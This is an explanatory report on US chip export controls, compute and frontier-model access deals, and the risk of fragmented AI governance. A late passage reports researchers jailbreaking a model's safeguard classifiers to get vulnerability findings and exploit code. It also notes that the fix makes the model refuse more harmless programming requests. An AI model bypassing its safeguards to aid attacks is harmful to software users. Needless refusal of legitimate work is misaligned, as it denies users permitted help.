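# Bilateral and multilateral agreements on AI compute and model access, and the risk of fragmented governance

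## Chips, computing capacity and model access as things states trade

In bilateral agreements on artificial intelligence (AI), two states bargain over who may buy advanced chips, where large data centres may be built, and who may use the strongest AI models. The United States is currently the main supplier state, meaning a state whose laws control the export of chips or models. Most others are recipient states, which need chips, computing capacity or models from abroad. In May 2025 the US government dropped a plan for worldwide limits on chip exports. It chose to negotiate access through bilateral agreements instead, according to Capacity Media's *US eases AI chip exports for allies, cracks down on Huawei hardware*.

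It is unclear whether bilateral deals make common rules harder to reach later. A government that has secured its chips through a bilateral deal may see little to gain from a treaty that gives everyone the same terms. This pessimistic case is called lock-in, meaning that past agreements make a better common agreement harder to reach. But the two parties to a deal also have to settle definitions, thresholds and inspection routines, which a later treaty could borrow. The outcome depends a good deal on what the states are trading, because chips, rented computing time and access to a model give the buyer very different kinds of security.

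### The three traded things

Compute is the computing capacity, mainly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. The simplest way to get it is to buy chips and install them in a data centre in the buyer's own country. The chips are shipped as freight, usually already mounted in servers. Because chips differ in performance, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls, rates them by total processing performance (TPP). TPP is roughly the number of trillions of operations a chip can perform each second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, performs about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is a little under 16,000.

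A supplier state has the most control over a chip before it ships, and that control weakens quickly afterwards. In May, BIS (2026) told exporters to keep seeking licences for chips bound for Chinese-owned firms outside China, but added that bona fide data-centre operators did not have to stop using chips they already held. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 tightened this somewhat. Operators abroad now need US authorisation to turn installed chips to a restricted use, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). The US still cannot shut down a server in Johor by issuing a rule, so its leverage comes from the operator's need for more chips. Operators who already serve restricted customers must get a licence within 90 days or face limits on future exports, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips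 Abroad* (2026).

The second way is to rent chips in somebody else's data centre and use them over a network. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how this became a large business in Southeast Asia. Companies with headquarters in China could not lawfully buy the most advanced chips, but it appeared that they could rent time on the same chips in a neighbouring country. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, estimates that such remote access could make up a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites this estimate from Nikkei Asia. It is a projection, so it is only a rough indication of scale.

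The November BIS rule applies once a data centre gives companies from restricted countries access to more than 12 million TPP in total. The Vanguard USA, citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100 chips or the similar H200, and dividing 12 million by an H100's TPP gives nearly the same number. The threshold measures how powerful the rented machines are and ignores how long the customer runs them, whereas compute providers usually bill by the chip-hour. An operator can easily cut off a customer by closing the account and renting the machines to someone else. This gives the host country some leverage of its own, since the building, the power supply and the operator all fall under its jurisdiction.

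Model access is permission to use a model, usually over the internet, without holding a copy of it. The user, or the user's software, sends a request to the developer's servers through a programming interface (an API), and the servers return an answer. Developers typically charge by the token, a fragment of text a few characters long. The most important fact for trade law is that the model does not move. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, points out that the models of firms such as OpenAI and Anthropic and their weights (the trained numerical parameters) stay in the United States, while customers worldwide use the models through cloud services.

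Access to a model can end within a day. In June 2026 Anthropic disabled two of its frontier models (those among the most capable at the time) for every customer on the day the US government restricted them; the Commerce Department lifted the restriction on 30 June, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Such a loss affects more than the people who use the models through chat. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned companies to look for internal tools, customer systems and automated agents that relied on the models but that nobody had thought of as exports.

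*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the influential argument that compute is the best point for governments to intervene, because they can detect it, count it and deny people access to it, whereas data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share and so hard to restrict. This is true of models whose weights have leaked and of open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights, because anyone with enough compute can run them and no government can recall the copies. The June episode points the other way for models that stay on their developers' servers, since access to them was the quickest of the three traded things to withdraw. A recipient state that owns chips and runs an open-weight model on them is therefore much harder to cut off than one that subscribes to a stronger model abroad, though it has to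 buy the hardware and may have to accept lower quality.

### Export licences and how far US law reaches

An export licence is a government's permission to send a controlled item to a particular recipient. In the United States, the exporter applies to BIS, stating the item, its destination, its recipient and its intended use. BIS can approve the application, with or without conditions, or refuse it. It nearly always refuses applications under a "presumption of denial", whereas under "case-by-case review" it weighs each one individually. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* moved the H200 and comparable chips for China from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, on condition that exporters certify, among other things, that supply in the United States is sufficient.

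Many exports need no licence. Before November 2026, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), exporters needed one for advanced AI chips going to about 40 countries, and for chips going anywhere to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China or another restricted country. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, on the ground that chips sent there are more likely than normal to reach forbidden users. A bilateral chip deal with the United States is therefore largely an understanding about how the United States will use its licensing power, under a regulation it can normally rewrite by itself.

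Foreign factories make most of the chips that US export controls target, and the foreign-direct product rule can bring those chips under US jurisdiction. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an item made abroad is subject to US export regulations if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant, or a major component of a plant, that is itself such a product. A chip made in Taiwan on machines derived from the specified US technology can therefore be subject to US rules even if it has never been in the United States. Whether the seller needs a licence depends on the item, the destination, the user and the use.

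The November rule restricts foreign factories more directly. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that chip fabricators and packaging firms anywhere now need a licence to transfer certain advanced chips unless the chip's designer has approved or authorised status. It adds that designers based in Israel, for example, cannot qualify as authorised.

US law has long treated some disclosures to foreign nationals inside the country as exports. If a laboratory in California shows controlled technology to a foreign colleague, the law "deems" this an export to the colleague's country. Permanent residents are exempt. BIS's *Deemed Exports* lists universities and high-technology firms among the usual applicants for licences for these exports. The definition in BIS's *§ 734.13 Export* (2025) covers "technology" and source code but expressly excludes object code, the machine-readable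 form in which software runs.

The June directive to Anthropic assumed that a person who asks a model a question receives technology. It required the firm to obtain a licence before exporting the two models to "any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the export would be the weights, the act of computing an answer, or the capability itself. The law firm Mayer Brown considers the claim novel in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), published on Mondaq. BIS had stated in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Congress has also been considering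 a Remote Access Security Act to give BIS authority over remote access, which suggests that BIS does not already have it.

The same doubt applies to rented compute. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had argued for the bill before issuing the November rule without it. This matters to a recipient state because an American promise to allow or refuse remote access has a weaker legal footing than a promise about shipping chips, and a court could narrow it.

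### Few firms at each stage

US law can reach so far partly because there are so few suppliers. Sastry and colleagues identify three stages of chip production that a small number of actors dominate: design, fabrication, and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which uses very short-wave light to print the finest circuit patterns on silicon. Weymouth's *Digital Disintegration* (2025) names the dominant chip companies as the American designer Nvidia, the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the Dutch machine-maker ASML. It also lists the cloud businesses of Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Alibaba for compute, and OpenAI, Anthropic and China's DeepSeek for frontier models. The chip stages lie in different countries, so even the United States must rely on either its allies' cooperation or the foreign-direct product rule.

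Weymouth concludes from this concentration that the leading firms are "digital warlords", who set the terms of access largely free of state oversight and trade it for cheap energy or investment in data centres. He argues that states respond by forming "techno-blocs", selective alliances of governments and firms that coordinate control of key inputs and shut others out. His account of the firms' leverage over smaller recipient states is plausible, but it seems to overstate their independence from Washington. In June 2026, one letter from the Commerce Secretary was enough to take a leading developer's best products off the market worldwide. A recipient state therefore has to deal with both the company that sells and the government that can stop the sale.

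### Forms of agreement

A bilateral agreement is one between two states, binding or not. The Technology Prosperity Deal, which the United States and the United Kingdom signed in September 2025, is a memorandum of understanding and so is not binding. A minilateral agreement is among a small group of chosen states, and others cannot join at will. Under AUKUS, for example, Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States agreed in 2021 to share submarine and other military technology. A multilateral agreement is open in principle to all states on common terms. Any state may join the Chemical Weapons Convention, for instance, and all members accept the same ban on chemical weapons.

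Several bilateral agreements can form a hub-and-spoke pattern, in which one state has separate agreements with many others that have none with each other. In the early 1950s the United States signed separate defence treaties with Japan, the Philippines and South Korea, but those three signed none with one another. The hub state knows the terms of every agreement and can use one partner's terms as leverage in negotiating with another. Weymouth describes looser blocs and allows that a state may belong to several at once, perhaps one for compute and another for energy.

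Two principles affect how a state's deal with one partner applies to others. Reciprocity means granting a benefit only in exchange for one judged equal in value. In 2025, Brazil resumed requiring visas from American, Canadian and Australian visitors because those countries required them from Brazilians. A most-favoured-nation rule instead obliges a state to give every party the best terms it gives any one of them. If a member of the World Trade Organization cuts its tariff on bicycles from another member to 5 percent, it must charge all members 5 percent, with exceptions such as free-trade areas.

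A most-favoured-nation rule for chips would extend a licence exemption for one country to all. No such rule binds the United States in practice because, as Weymouth observes, semiconductor export controls fall largely outside World Trade Organization rules or rely on the organization's exceptions for national security. States instead negotiate access reciprocally, which favours those with something to offer, such as capital, cheap electricity or a useful location.

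### Three meanings of fragmentation

Fragmentation is the division of governance into separate arrangements with different rules, members or terms of access. People who complain about it often mean different problems.

One form of fragmentation is governments regulating the same activity in different ways. A data centre in Malaysia must now satisfy American checks on who its customers are and who owns them, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that operators there will also have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Divergent rules cost money and give firms a reason to move to wherever the rules are mildest.

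Unequal access is a separate problem, and uniform rules do not solve it. Under the November rule, a company with an American parent can receive chips in Malaysia without a licence if the supplier files monthly reports, while a Malaysian company there needs a licence. The earlier worldwide plan sorted countries into classes with better or worse access. A multilateral treaty could do the same if its members agreed.

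The third problem is closed blocs of states that cannot verify each other's conduct or warn each other of danger. For example, a bloc might be unable to check that a rival has no more chips than it declared, or to warn it of an accident or a newly discovered capability. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips as one possible instrument. A registry that covered only one bloc's chips would omit its rivals' chips, which that bloc most wants to know about.

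A single deal can affect equality of access, consistency of rules and openness between rival blocs in different ways. If a supplier state exempts one recipient from licensing, access becomes more unequal because the recipient's neighbours are now worse off by comparison, but no government's safety rules change and no channel between rivals closes. If the recipient must instead copy the supplier's customer checks and remove a rival power's equipment, the two countries' rules converge, and using the same clause in twenty deals would extend that convergence to twenty countries. The bloc also becomes slightly more closed. An agreement between two rivals merely to report serious AI accidents to each other would open a channel between blocs without giving anyone more chips.

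Hub-and-spoke governance can be quite uniform and still leave most members uninformed about what the others receive. The November rule requires monthly reports to BIS, but it does not require anyone to tell Thailand what Brazil has received. China, whose companies' use of the chips is the reason for the rule, has no part in the exchange.

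## How agreements on chips and data centres work

### One worldwide formula, then separate deals

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI diffusion rule, the worldwide plan that the United States dropped that May. The rule put every country into one of three tiers, with close allies at the top, countries under a US arms embargo (including China) at the bottom, and most of the world in between. For most countries it also created "validated end-user" programmes, according to AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025). These would have let companies that met security and reporting conditions import chips under a standing approval.

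Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) calculate in *How to Gauge Whether Trump’s AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries* that, under the rule, a foreign company with stringent security could have bought the equivalent of 320,000 H100 chips by 2027. They expected this to leave the company about a year, or one generation, behind the frontier. Trusted US companies could each have put up to 7 percent of their computing capacity in any one of a broad group of countries, including the Gulf states. Any government could use the rule's formula to work out what its own and its neighbours' companies could buy, which is much harder when each country negotiates separately.

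Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. BIS abandoned the rule 48 hours before that deadline, the research company Kharon reported. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) mentions protests from industry and US allies. BIS called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

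BIS had announced that it would not enforce the rule, but had not repealed it. After a decision on the matter by Congress's audit office, the law firm Pillsbury wrote that the rule was still legally in effect and that companies had to judge for themselves the risk of ignoring it. BIS formally rescinded most of the rule on 19 November 2026, a year and a half after the announcement. Holland & Knight notes that the repeal also removed a US export control on the weights of advanced models.

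The November rule replaces the worldwide tiers with narrower controls. It has an exemption for American-owned companies, which the five countries newly on the licensing list cannot extend to their own firms just by signing an agreement with Washington. An agreement can still lead to a special rule, and the clearest example is the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

### The UAE deal

In May 2025 the United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for cooperating on AI and semiconductors. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy wrote at the time that the US government was reportedly considering letting G42, an Emirati AI company, import the equivalent of more than a million H100 chips by 2027. That was over three times what the diffusion rule would have allowed a single foreign company, and they thought it could be enough to build the world's largest AI training cluster.

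The best-known project is Stargate UAE, a data-centre deal between OpenAI and Emirati partners. Leicht's *The Future of AI Export Deals* classifies it as a "sovereign compute" deal, meaning one that provides enough chips for almost any purpose. He expects G42 to use the chips to serve customers across the region and later to train its own models.

The framework could not have much effect until US regulations changed, which took fourteen months. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), a BIS regulation effective from 10 July 2026, moved the UAE into the group of countries that get the most favourable treatment under US export law. For other countries in this group, BIS does not enforce the licence requirement for AI chips. It kept the requirement for the UAE, except for UAE government agencies, two Emirati AI companies, and certain American AI companies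 and their local subsidiaries.

The US rule extending favourable export treatment to the UAE covers a chip shipment only if the final recipient and every end user are government agencies or companies on the approved list. Any other company has to request an advisory opinion from BIS, which decides case by case, considering US security and foreign policy interests and the company's past compliance with the rules. Squire Patton Boggs' *US extends EAR enhanced favourable treatment to the UAE* (2026) corrects some press reports that the rule made military goods, satellites and AI hardware licence-free for the UAE.

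The two Emirati companies must also "become U.S. companies" by 6 April 2027 or apply again to keep their approval. A year earlier, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had similarly recommended that large shipments go to joint ventures with American firms or to subsidiaries of those firms, because the US government has more ways to hold an American company responsible if chips go missing. The requirement is a major concession for the UAE, since part of the appeal of having its own AI companies is presumably that they are Emirati.

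BIS describes the UAE's side of the bargain broadly. It values Emirati direct investment in the United States at over $1 trillion, without separating money already invested from pledges. It also cites the UAE's help against Iran, its role in a recent military operation, and its work with the BIS officer in the country who monitors trade in sensitive goods. The chips are therefore one part of a much larger military and commercial relationship, and a country without oil wealth or military bases could not easily make the same bargain.

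The security conditions are harder to assess. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that BIS justified the rule partly by the UAE's commitments to protect US technology. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy had suggested that companies receiving many chips should cut their financial ties to China and remove Huawei equipment, that large data centres should follow the US National Security Agency's guidance on AI security, and that Chinese customers should not be able to train advanced models there remotely. In its published explanation of the rule, BIS does not set out terms this detailed, but it does say that the general US restrictions on dangerous users and uses still apply to approved companies.

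The explanation does not give a number of chips either. The figure of a million H100s comes from reports about a negotiation, so it does not show how many chips BIS has licensed or how many have arrived. The new rule will also make these numbers harder to track through licences, because approved recipients no longer need them, and BIS therefore expects about 50 fewer licence applications a year.

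The United States could easily end the arrangement. BIS made the rule without asking for public comments, because US law exempts export rules of this kind from the usual procedure, and it could withdraw the rule the same way. It has not done so yet. The November rule again required licences for the UAE but kept the exception for approved recipients.

### Saudi Arabia and the US allies

The United States also reached a chip deal with Saudi Arabia in May 2025. Its first phase allowed Humain, a new state-backed AI company, to buy 18,000 of Nvidia's latest chips. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy count one of these recent chips, the GB200, as about 2.5 H100s. If Humain's chips are similar, the first phase is equivalent to about 45,000 H100s, or a seventh of what the diffusion rule would have allowed one well-secured foreign company. They consider the first phase large enough for serious commercial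 use but too small to threaten the US lead. Company announcements suggested much larger sales later, of hundreds of thousands of chips over five years.

In both Gulf states, most of the chips could go to a single company close to the government. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy would have preferred to split them among several competitors, because that would make it harder for a state to gather them all for one very large model.

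The Technology Prosperity Deals with the UK, Japan and South Korea are different, mainly because companies from these countries can generally import AI chips without a US licence. The United States has no restriction to lift, so the deals are about cooperation and investment. The British deal came with Stargate UK, another OpenAI project, which Leicht puts at only 20,000 H100 equivalents for specific uses in the public sector.

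The Japanese and South Korean deals followed in October 2025, during President Trump's trip to Asia, and include cooperation on AI exports and supply chains. Mintz's *White House Pursues Multilateral Approach To AI Leadership Amid Trade Negotiations* (2025) describes many of the agreements from that trip as non-binding, with formal contracts still to come.

| Agreement | Date | Legal force | What the US side gives | What the partner gives | How it can end |
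|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE | May 2025; US rule in July 2026 | The US rule binds exporters | Licence-free chips for approved recipients | Investment, export controls, two firms that become US companies | BIS changes the rule or the approved list |
| Saudi Arabia | May 2025 | Depends on US export licences | 18,000 Nvidia chips for Humain in the first phase | Orders for US chips | BIS refuses further licences |
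| UK | September 2025 | Non-binding memorandum | Technology cooperation, with Stargate UK alongside | Technology cooperation | Either side stops cooperating |
| Japan and South Korea | October 2025 | Non-binding memoranda | Cooperation on AI exports and supply chains | The same | Either side stops cooperating |

All of these agreements are fairly easy to end formally, but Leicht points out that a country that buys a data centre is largely stuck with it. The contract may require the country to run one developer's models. Even without that requirement, the chips may work best with that developer's models, which he thinks is one reason AI companies want to design their own chips. The buyer also needs maintenance and new models for years afterwards. He argues that OpenAI can call such projects "sovereign" only because they give a country more control than an ordinary ChatGPT subscription does.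 A government could therefore end its agreement with Washington and still depend on an American company.

A trade agreement with the United States does not protect a country from later US export restrictions. In October 2025 Malaysia signed one that lowered US tariffs on its goods, and it promised not to ban or limit rare earth exports to the United States. According to Mintz, Malaysian firms also committed to buying about $150 billion of American semiconductors, aircraft and data-centre equipment over five years. Thirteen months later BIS put Malaysia on the licensing list. Malaysian companies now need permission from BIS to buy advanced AI chips, even to meet that commitment.

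This also gives the United States something new to offer. It could not bargain with Malaysia over a licence exemption while Malaysian companies needed no licence, but now it can, as it did with the UAE. Listing the five countries has this effect on their bargaining position whether or not BIS intended it.

### The American AI Exports Program

The United States also promotes AI exports through companies. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program on 21 October 2025 to carry out an order by President Trump. Under the programme, a group of companies proposes a "full-stack" package for a foreign market. The package combines computing hardware with AI models, software and applications, so the buyer gets a working system from one set of suppliers.

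According to Mintz, Commerce reviews each proposal with the departments of State, Defense and Energy and the White House science office. If they select it, a group of government agencies helps the companies win the business, and US embassies and trade officers abroad promote it. Commerce also planned a website to connect American companies with foreign buyers. At the launch, the department was still asking the public which regions to prioritise and what support to offer, with answers due by 28 November 2025, so there were no packages to approve yet.

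Companies that stay close to the US government get marketing help, and Leicht expects them to have less trouble with export limits too. Foreign governments may also buy from them partly to please Washington. In his view, though, it is harder to sell a data centre as a way for a country to become independent when US officials have said repeatedly that they want the world to run on American AI. He thinks the government should let some companies export without its visible support and save its help for difficult markets that would otherwise get nothing.

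The programme could make AI rules more uniform, though on American terms. Mintz reports that the US government wants to use market access and technology support to bring Southeast Asian countries, Japan and South Korea into line with US standards and export controls.

### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is a US-led group of countries that cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched it on 12 December 2025. He signed the founding declaration with representatives of Japan, Israel, Australia, Singapore, South Korea and the UK, according to Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026). ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) counts 25 signatories by August 2026, including the EU, which joined in June.

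The declaration exists alongside bilateral deals. In June 2026 The National (2026) reported that Helberg was working with the UAE on an "AI Acceleration Partnership". ORF America's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* calls the combination a hub-and-spoke model and presents this as a strength, because the United States can draw on what each partner does best.

At a summit in June 2026, the United States also presented the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate statement on AI policy that 35 countries had signed by August. The signatories committed to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). The statement matters for common rules because it sets out a shared position on how much to regulate, although that position favours fewer rules.

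Helberg told the Financial Times that groups such as the G7 and G20 were not well suited to building networks for AI innovation, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. He also said that Pax Silica would help to shape an American alternative to efforts such as the UN's Global Digital Compact, a broad agreement on digital cooperation. He objected to the compact's emphasis on "digital sovereignty", which he thought could push countries to spend money on inefficient copies of the same technology. His comments are fairly direct evidence that the United States does not see Pax Silica as a step towards a UN agreement.

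### The San Francisco Declaration

On 15 November 2026 the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Qatar, Singapore, the UAE and the UK signed the San Francisco Declaration. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) contains the full text. The signatories agree that protecting AI supply chains is a shared task, which includes protecting "sensitive technologies" and "critical infrastructure". Sensitive technologies are those that would give a hostile actor a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage. Critical infrastructure includes ports, communications networks and energy systems.

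These definitions are very broad, and the text does not list specific technologies. Mint, citing the Financial Times, reports that the signatories plan to draw up a joint list. The participants also had to compromise on the subject of the declaration. It refers to "super intelligence", and a footnote explains that for some participants this means artificial intelligence.

The main practical step is a plan for five working groups. They would deal with:

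- policies that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important sectors
- cooperation on supply chains
- "safe harbors" and hubs for supply-chain security
- the security and resilience of AI

If the groups start work, members could talk regularly to each other rather than only to Washington, making the pattern less hub-and-spoke. The joint list could also be useful for a wider agreement later.

Key4biz's *Pax Silica USA e “dichiarazione di San Francisco* describes the declaration as a non-binding political agreement that provides no money and gives no member a share of production. It also warns that European governments could end up coordinating restrictions without getting equivalent guarantees of access. The EU had not yet signed, and officials in Brussels had reservations about the declaration's vague definitions and possible effects on the EU's freedom to make its own rules. Helberg expected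 Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden to sign within days, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Seoul joins U.S.-led AI pact as Washington rallies allies before Trump-Xi talks*.

Membership of Pax Silica does not protect a country from new US chip restrictions. Singapore was a founding member and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, the same day that BIS (2026) released the rule that put it on the licensing list. BIS stated that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, whereas the State Department runs Pax Silica. A country can therefore have good relations with the State Department and still face new restrictions from the parts of the US government that decide on chips. In March, the Carnegie Endowment (2026) had contrasted Pax Silica with the diffusion rule because Pax Silica aimed to give trusted partners access to American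 technology and had no licensing requirements attached "yet". The declaration still has none, and Singapore's licensing requirements came from the separate BIS rule.

### China's objection and the US reply

China objected to the declaration. Mao Ning, a foreign ministry spokesperson, said that AI should benefit all of humanity and that China opposed closed, exclusive groups and the division of countries along ideological lines, VOA reported. The US has maintained since the launch that Pax Silica is "not about isolating others", in the words of the State Department quoted by LatestLY. A source familiar with the declaration told Korea JoongAng Daily that it does not single out China.

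The text never mentions China, but the signatories promise to coordinate against "economic coercion" and "non-market policies and practices", which are common American complaints about China. They also want to keep sensitive technology away from hostile actors, and Mint describes the planned list as protection against Chinese influence. The group therefore seems to be aimed largely at China, though its members have not agreed to cut China off. The United States was also preparing talks with China on warning each other about AI dangers, even though the two countries belong to rival groups.

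### What China offers other countries

China competes for many of the same countries and has long offered them more than chips. Leicht describes two approaches that have worked well for it. Chinese companies have sold ready-made computing, transport and energy systems that a country can start using quickly. They have also sent engineers abroad, especially to Southeast Asia, to fit their software into local systems. He thinks this has made Chinese software hard to replace across much of that region. Fitting software into local systems takes more work than selling a data centre, and he suggests that American companies may neglect it.

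Mint reports that some recent models from Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Qwen, perform about as well as ChatGPT and Claude. Several of these developers release open-weight models, which foreign companies can use without any agreement between governments.

Chips are probably the weakest part of China's offer. Chinese companies have been renting American chips in Southeast Asia on a large scale, which suggests that China has too few advanced chips of its own to export many. A country might therefore combine American chips with Chinese models, if its agreement with the United States allows it.

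Some US partners also work with China. The Carnegie Endowment notes that the UAE has increasingly worked with China to develop its AI capacity, and that Americans worry about India's growing dependence on Chinese technology. The UAE and India both signed the San Francisco Declaration. The requirement that two Emirati companies become American may be partly intended to limit ties with China, although BIS does not give this as a reason.

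China's strongest bargaining tool may be its supply of rare earths to the United States. Chipmakers and other advanced industries need these materials, and China has tightened export controls on them. Before President Trump met Xi Jinping in November 2026, Korea JoongAng Daily expected the talks to focus on a possible exchange of Chinese rare earths for American AI technology. Such a deal could change how many advanced chips are left for other buyers, including the members of Pax Silica, which would not take part in the talks.

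## How access to frontier models is granted and withdrawn

The published terms of the chip agreements give no country a right to use the strongest American models. Until June 2026, the developers mostly decided who could use these models. The US government then used export law to bar all foreigners from two new models, and relented less than three weeks later. Several allies asked for access in the meantime, so the episode is fairly good evidence of what an ally can expect when its needs conflict with American security concerns.

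### Project Glasswing

In early April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was very good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic kept it off general sale because attackers could also use it to find flaws. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders repair important software before other developers had similar models, which Anthropic expected within 6 to 12 months. By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026).

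On 2 June Anthropic extended the project to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, in fields such as power, water and healthcare. It looked for organisations where a successful attack could be catastrophic, and estimated that for most of them a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before getting the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reported that the company declined to name them. The countries included Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea, according to Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries*, which cites the Financial Times.

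Anthropic discussed the expansion with the US government, but it did not need a deal between governments to offer the model to a French or Indian organisation. However, access depended on one company's view of who mattered most. The Star's *G7 leaders discuss 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models* (2026) reported that no European bank had Mythos in mid-June, although cybersecurity experts were particularly worried about attacks on banks.

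The US government was also starting to seek early access to frontier models. An executive order of 2 June, the day of the Glasswing expansion, set up a voluntary scheme for developers to offer "covered frontier models" to the government for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. The British defence think tank RUSI points out in *Gatekeeping the Frontier* that the threshold for a "covered" model is classified, so foreign governments cannot tell which models fall under the scheme.

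### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general sale and had strong safeguards. These included classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that detect and block requests that could help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few Glasswing partners received it.

Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised this with White House officials on Friday 12 June, according to PBS. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's directive at 5:21 that afternoon.

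The directive covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic. It was formally a licence requirement, so Anthropic could in principle have asked for permission to serve particular foreigners. But Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

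An online service can usually estimate which country a user is in, but the directive depended on citizenship. It applied to a French engineer in Chicago but not to an American tourist in Paris. Business customers made the problem harder. The law firm Greenberg Traurig points out that an American company's internal tools may pass on requests from its foreign employees. Anthropic would have needed its customers to check their own employees' citizenship, and there was no time to arrange that on a Friday evening.

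Foreign partners in Glasswing lost the newer model, Mythos 5, or the prospect of it, but probably not the whole programme. Anthropic said that access to all its other models would continue, which presumably included the older Mythos Preview. Clubic, a French technology site, reported that about 150 organisations had been using Mythos 5 and lost it, but this may overstate the effect. The June expansion concerned Mythos Preview, and many of the new partners may not have passed the security checks in the ten days before the directive.

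### The partial release and the end of the controls

On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and institutions, many of them members of Glasswing. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter solved the nationality problem by approving organisations instead of individuals. Anthropic and the approved companies could let their foreign employees use the model without a licence, according to Reuters' *US allows Anthropic to release Mythos AI to 'trusted' US organizations* (2026). Companies not on the list still needed a licence.

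This arrangement was much more workable than the original directive, but it made access depend on a list whose criteria were secret. John Coleman of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, an American free speech group, complained that nobody knew how the government had picked the companies or why it had left out the rest. The arrangement also favoured American organisations over foreign ones for the first time in the dispute, whereas the shutdown had affected both equally.

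The department withdrew the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 remained unavailable to Anthropic's other Glasswing partners, including the foreign ones, while the company discussed with the government when they could have it.

In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, takes these three conditions from a letter by Lutnick that Reuters had seen. Anthropic's own account is more detailed:

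- It will give the government early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign staff to help test them.
- It will quickly tell the government about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will set up teams for joint research and supply computing capacity for government testing.
- It will work with the government and other developers on a voluntary security standard for the industry.

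Anthropic describes this list as a mix of existing work and new proposals. It had already been cooperating with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, so it is hard to tell how much it conceded.

It also trained a new classifier, which blocks the technique Amazon found more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming, which affects customers in every country.

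### Was the directive justified?

The government's general worry was that military or intelligence agencies in China, Russia and other hostile countries could misuse such models. CIA director John Ratcliffe compared the capabilities of the most advanced models to nuclear weapons. Fable 5 had the abilities of Mythos 5 behind a set of safeguards, and a government that learns of one flaw in those safeguards may reasonably fear there are others.

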